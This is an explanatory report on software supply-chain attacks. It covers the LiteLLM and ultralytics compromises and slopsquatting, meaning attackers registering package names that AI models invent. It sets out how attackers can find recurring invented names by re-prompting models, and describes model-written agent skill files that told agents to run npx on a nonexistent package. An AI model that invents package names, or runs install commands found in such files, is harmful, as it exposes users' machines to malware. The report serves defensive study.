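A company can cover that gap by waiting before it installs new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious packages were on PyPI for 40 minutes in March and under two hours in October. But waiting only helps if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. The March malware was found by a user who had installed it, while Upwind found the October malware in 26 minutes. The malicious MemTensor versions were still available on npm when Lakshmanan wrote about them, so a short delay might have failed there. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

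Two-person approval failed in October because the attacker had two people's tokens. LiteLLM had made this easier earlier that week by letting any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish more often. It normally required approval from a special account locked to a device in its office, though Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token could have removed that rule anyway. Approval did force the attacker to override the restrictions openly about an hour and a half before the release, but that helps only if somebody is watching for it. In March the attackers apparently bypassed LiteLLM's release process.

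Short-lived publishing credentials would probably have stopped the March attack. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI recognizes a project's workflow and gives it a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. The malicious LiteLLM releases came five days after the attack on Trivy, by which time a short-lived credential would probably have expired. Projects also need to revoke their old tokens, as the second pair of ultralytics versions showed.

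LiteLLM moved to short-lived credentials after March, but they did not stop the October attack. The attacker controlled the workflow that PyPI trusted, so PyPI accepted the upload. Signatures have the same weakness. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious version, and the signature correctly showed where the package came from. In November the company stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers can no longer steal one, but this would not stop someone who controls the pipeline.

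Replacing exposed keys is the simplest of these defences, and it would have helped most in October. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, this attack could not have happened as it did. Replacing exposed keys would also have prevented the second pair of malicious ultralytics versions. Users who installed 1.107.0 needed to replace their keys quickly, given how soon the attacker tried the Amazon credentials. They also needed to do this from a clean machine, because the hourly component could steal the new keys too.

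Tensorlake complicates this advice because its malware kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and, if the owner revoked it, ran a command from the attacker that probably destroyed data. It is safer to shut down the infected machine before revoking the token from another machine, even though the attacker can keep using the token until then.

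## Package names invented by AI, 2023 to 2026

Attackers had to take over part of a real project to get malware into ultralytics or LiteLLM. Slopsquatting is easier because the attacker needs only an unclaimed name that AI models recommend, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload.

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, described the danger in 2023 and then tested it. Willison summarizes the test in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Lanyado asked several models 2,500 coding questions and noted which invented names came up repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`. A command-line tool of that name exists, but developers install it as part of a package with a different name. In January 2024, Lanyado published a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

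Nobody knows how many of those downloads followed a model's advice. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages add to the count, and someone who knew the tool might guess the name without a model's help. But *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the problem, reports that other projects did adopt the package as a dependency.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. The software developer Nesbitt (2025) recalls a conversation with Seth Larson about 404 logs, a registry's records of requests for packages that don't exist. The logs could show which invented names developers were trying to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The logs would be just as useful to an attacker, because every entry is a name that somebody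 has tried to install. Nesbitt has since heard the logs called "toxic waste".

### How often models invent names, and how often they repeat them

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but they tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are historical. They took questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and had a model write more tasks from the descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models then produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers compared each recommended package with a full list of packages on PyPI or npm.

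Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Thirteen of the sixteen models were open, so the widely quoted 19.7% is a poor guide to how often the tools most developers were paying for invented packages.

How often a model invents package names matters less to an attacker than whether it repeats them, because the attacker has to predict a name and register it before the victim asks the model. A model that gave the same wrong name in 1% of its answers would be a much better target than one that invented names in 20% of its answers but never repeated one.

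Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented package names by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find useful names by repeating a prompt and keeping the names that recur. However, the researchers reused identical prompts, so the test doesn't show how often developers who word a question differently would get the same name. They also found that 81% of the invented names were unique to the model that produced them, which limits how many people an attacker can reach by registering one name.

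In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. Earlier versions of the paper reported 4.62% to 6.10%, but Churilov corrected the figures in November after checking every name against the live registries. The largest correction involved correct code that the earlier versions had counted as an error because a Python module's name differed from that of the package containing it.

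The best model in the older study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so there is little sign that the best models have improved. The comparison isn't exact, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the model which packages it needed, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now invents package names about as rarely as its commercial rivals. Other models still do so much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

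These rates are per package, and a program often needs several. If 5% of recommended packages are invented, a program that uses four has about an 18.5% chance of including at least one invented name, because the chance that all four are real is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an obscure task is likely to produce several at once, so the true figure is probably lower. Most answers also involve fewer packages. Only 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers in Churilov's test contained an invented name, partly because many named no package.

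An invented name is harmless until somebody registers it, because the installation fails. Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, and people registered 25 of them (roughly 1%) over about six months. If the registered names come up as often as the others, the four-package program has about a 0.2% chance of including a newly registered name. This estimate excludes any name that an attacker had registered before the test, because the study counts a package that already existed as real.

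All five models invented the same 104 names. The earlier versions of the paper reported 127. These names are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who knew them would need to register few packages to reach users of four companies' models.

Churilov sent that list privately to PyPI's security team and Socket on 29 April 2026, then published it by mistake the next day and didn't remove it completely until November. In that time somebody registered one of the 104 names, and the package was empty. The rate was about the same for names that Churilov had never published. Attackers evidently didn't rush to use the list, but the sample is small, and the test could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

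Someone did publish malware on npm under one of the unpublished names, and npm later removed it. Malware had been published under at least 23 other names that the models suggested before the test took place. This doesn't prove that the attackers consulted a model. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by one character, so a typosquatter might choose them without AI.

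### The reported attacks

Lakshmanan doesn't seem to have written an article devoted to slopsquatting. The idea appears in The Hacker News' coverage of two npm campaigns, but there is little evidence in either case that a model invented the package names.

The first is PhantomRaven. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that the campaign had put 126 malicious packages on npm, with more than 86,000 installs. The packages looked harmless, but each listed a dependency at the attacker's web address. npm's website displayed this as "0 Dependencies", and security scanners did not follow the address. When a developer installed the package, npm fetched the dependency and ran its install script, which collected email addresses, access tokens and details of the machine.

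Koi Security, which named the campaign, claimed that the attacker had chosen package names that AI models invent. One of its examples is `unused-imports`, for which the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi argued that an assistant "might suggest" the shorter name, but its report includes no example of a model doing so. Koi also asserted that victims had installed the packages on the advice of AI, but didn't explain how it knew.

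Several of the names have a simpler explanation. ESLint and Babel, the tools these plug-ins belong to, let developers leave off the prefix in their settings files, so the short names were already in a great many projects. A person could mistake one for a package name, as could a model. Other names on Koi's list, such as `airbnb-types` and `twilio-react`, look more like guesses at companies' private packages, which would make them examples of dependency confusion.

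Lakshmanan's follow-up, *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (The Hacker News, 18 September 2026), reports findings by the security company CrowdStrike. The person behind PhantomRaven claims to be a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds security flaws for rewards, and to have collected bounties from at least nine organizations. CrowdStrike had not seen the stolen data for sale on online criminal marketplaces, and concluded that the operator probably used the malware only to find flaws to report.

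This fits dependency confusion well. Alex Birsan, who made that attack famous in 2021, earned more than $130,000 in bounties from it, according to Nesbitt. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, attributes to bug bounty researchers between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database from October 2024 to January 2025.

CrowdStrike concluded with high confidence that a language model had written the malware, based on the wordy comments, the placeholder code and a statistical analysis of the text. That finding does not establish that a model invented the package names. Lakshmanan's article nevertheless repeats the slopsquatting label as background, without Koi's reasons or any doubt about them. The October article had attributed the claim to Koi.

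The second campaign put nearly 800 packages on npm in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware, as writing that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The headline of McCarty's source, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, omits the hedge, as does the headline of a French article by Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations"). OpenSourceMalware does not report prompting any model to see whether it would produce the names.

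*'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, by the software security company Sonatype, offers a more convincing account and doesn't mention hallucination. Sonatype found that the attacker appeared to be generating names automatically by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words. One example resembles `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`, which a model seems very unlikely to recommend.

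Dolyame is a Russian payment service, and the Mac version of the malware contains the addresses of two Russian financial companies. The Hacker News also reported a suspicion that the campaign grew out of an earlier one based on dependency confusion. The attacker was more likely imitating private packages than exploiting a model's mistakes. None of these reports identifies anyone who installed one of the packages.

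### A name that agents spread

The clearest example of an invented package name in real use involved no attacker. On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered `react-codeshift` on npm. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that nobody had ever published a package with that name, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it.

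The name seems to combine those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido traced it to a batch of 47 "agent skills", files of instructions for AI agents, that a language model had written. People copied the files into other projects and translated them into Japanese without checking the `npx` command they contained. `npx` downloads a package and runs it immediately, so an attacker who had registered the name would have been able to run code on every machine where an agent followed the instructions.

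Eriksen's package was empty but began to receive downloads, some of which Eriksen attributes to agents. Unlike in the two npm campaigns, there is good evidence here that a model made up the name, and there is a plausible route from there to an installation.

It also shows another way for a name to recur. In Spracklen's tests, the model had to repeat its mistake. Here it may have made the mistake only once, and people then spread the name by copying the file, so a better model would not correct the existing copies.

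Giving an agent access to the web doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Slopsquatting*, Park's Trend Micro study of coding agents, includes a case from a "deep research" tool, which searches the web before it answers. The danger also extends beyond packages. In HalluSquatting, an attack that became public in July 2026, agents themselves fetch code repositories whose names a model has invented. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a similar problem with invented web domains. PyPI and npm can't block these names because other services issue them.

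### Defences against invented names

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because the installer already does this and the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on a developer's own computer. A classifier flagged package names in the models' answers 179 times, and in about half of those cases the name existed on PyPI, so the check would have passed. One was `skimage`, which a developer might easily install in place of the real package, `scikit-image`.

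The classifier had flagged the existing packages because their metadata looked suspicious. This reputation check is more useful than an existence check because an attacker's package usually starts with no history. It also makes mistakes, such as flagging `taskgraph`, which belongs to a real Mozilla project.

A package's age is harder to fake than its popularity. Download counts are a poor guide, since Lanyado's harmless package reached 30,000. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have blocked `react-codeshift` when Eriksen published it. But an attacker can register a name and wait, and PhantomRaven ran for about two months before Koi noticed it.

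Asking a person to approve each installation helps only if the person has enough information to judge the package. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes the usual prompt, which gives the package's name and version and asks whether to proceed. Nothing in it distinguishes malware from a real tool, and Eriksen admits, "I would've just hit y." A prompt that also gave the package's age, publisher and source code would be better, though people who see dozens of prompts a day will probably stop reading them. Turning off npm's install scripts would have stopped PhantomRaven's main payload but not the August malware, which ran when a program imported the package.

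An approved list is the strongest of these defences. If a company lets its developers and agents install only packages that someone has reviewed, an invented package won't install, even if an attacker has registered its name. Spracklen and colleagues call this approach blunt because the list needs constant checking and updating. That is a burden for a researcher who tries new libraries every week, but less of a problem for a team whose programs mostly use the same few hundred packages. The list is also easy to enforce on an agent, because the agent can run in an environment that reaches only the company's own registry. An approved list would not have stopped the LiteLLM attacks, since LiteLLM would have been on many companies' lists. Version pinning was the better protection against those attacks.

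Registries can protect all their users by reserving names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the names on the earlier list open to registration. On npm, four of the 104 shared names belong to an organization's reserved namespace, and npm often puts a placeholder where it has removed malware so that nobody can reuse the name. Reserving the remaining shared names would take little effort and would cover a large share of the invented mentions in Churilov's test, but it could not cover every invented name. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 distinct ones, and new models will add others.

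Model developers can also try to reduce the errors. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, which cut its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%. But its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss that few developers would accept.

A gentler method is to give the model a selection of real package names before it answers. In the 2026 comparison of eight models, this lowered the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. The names have to come from a vetted list, because a model that consults the live registry will find the attacker's package there and treat it as real.
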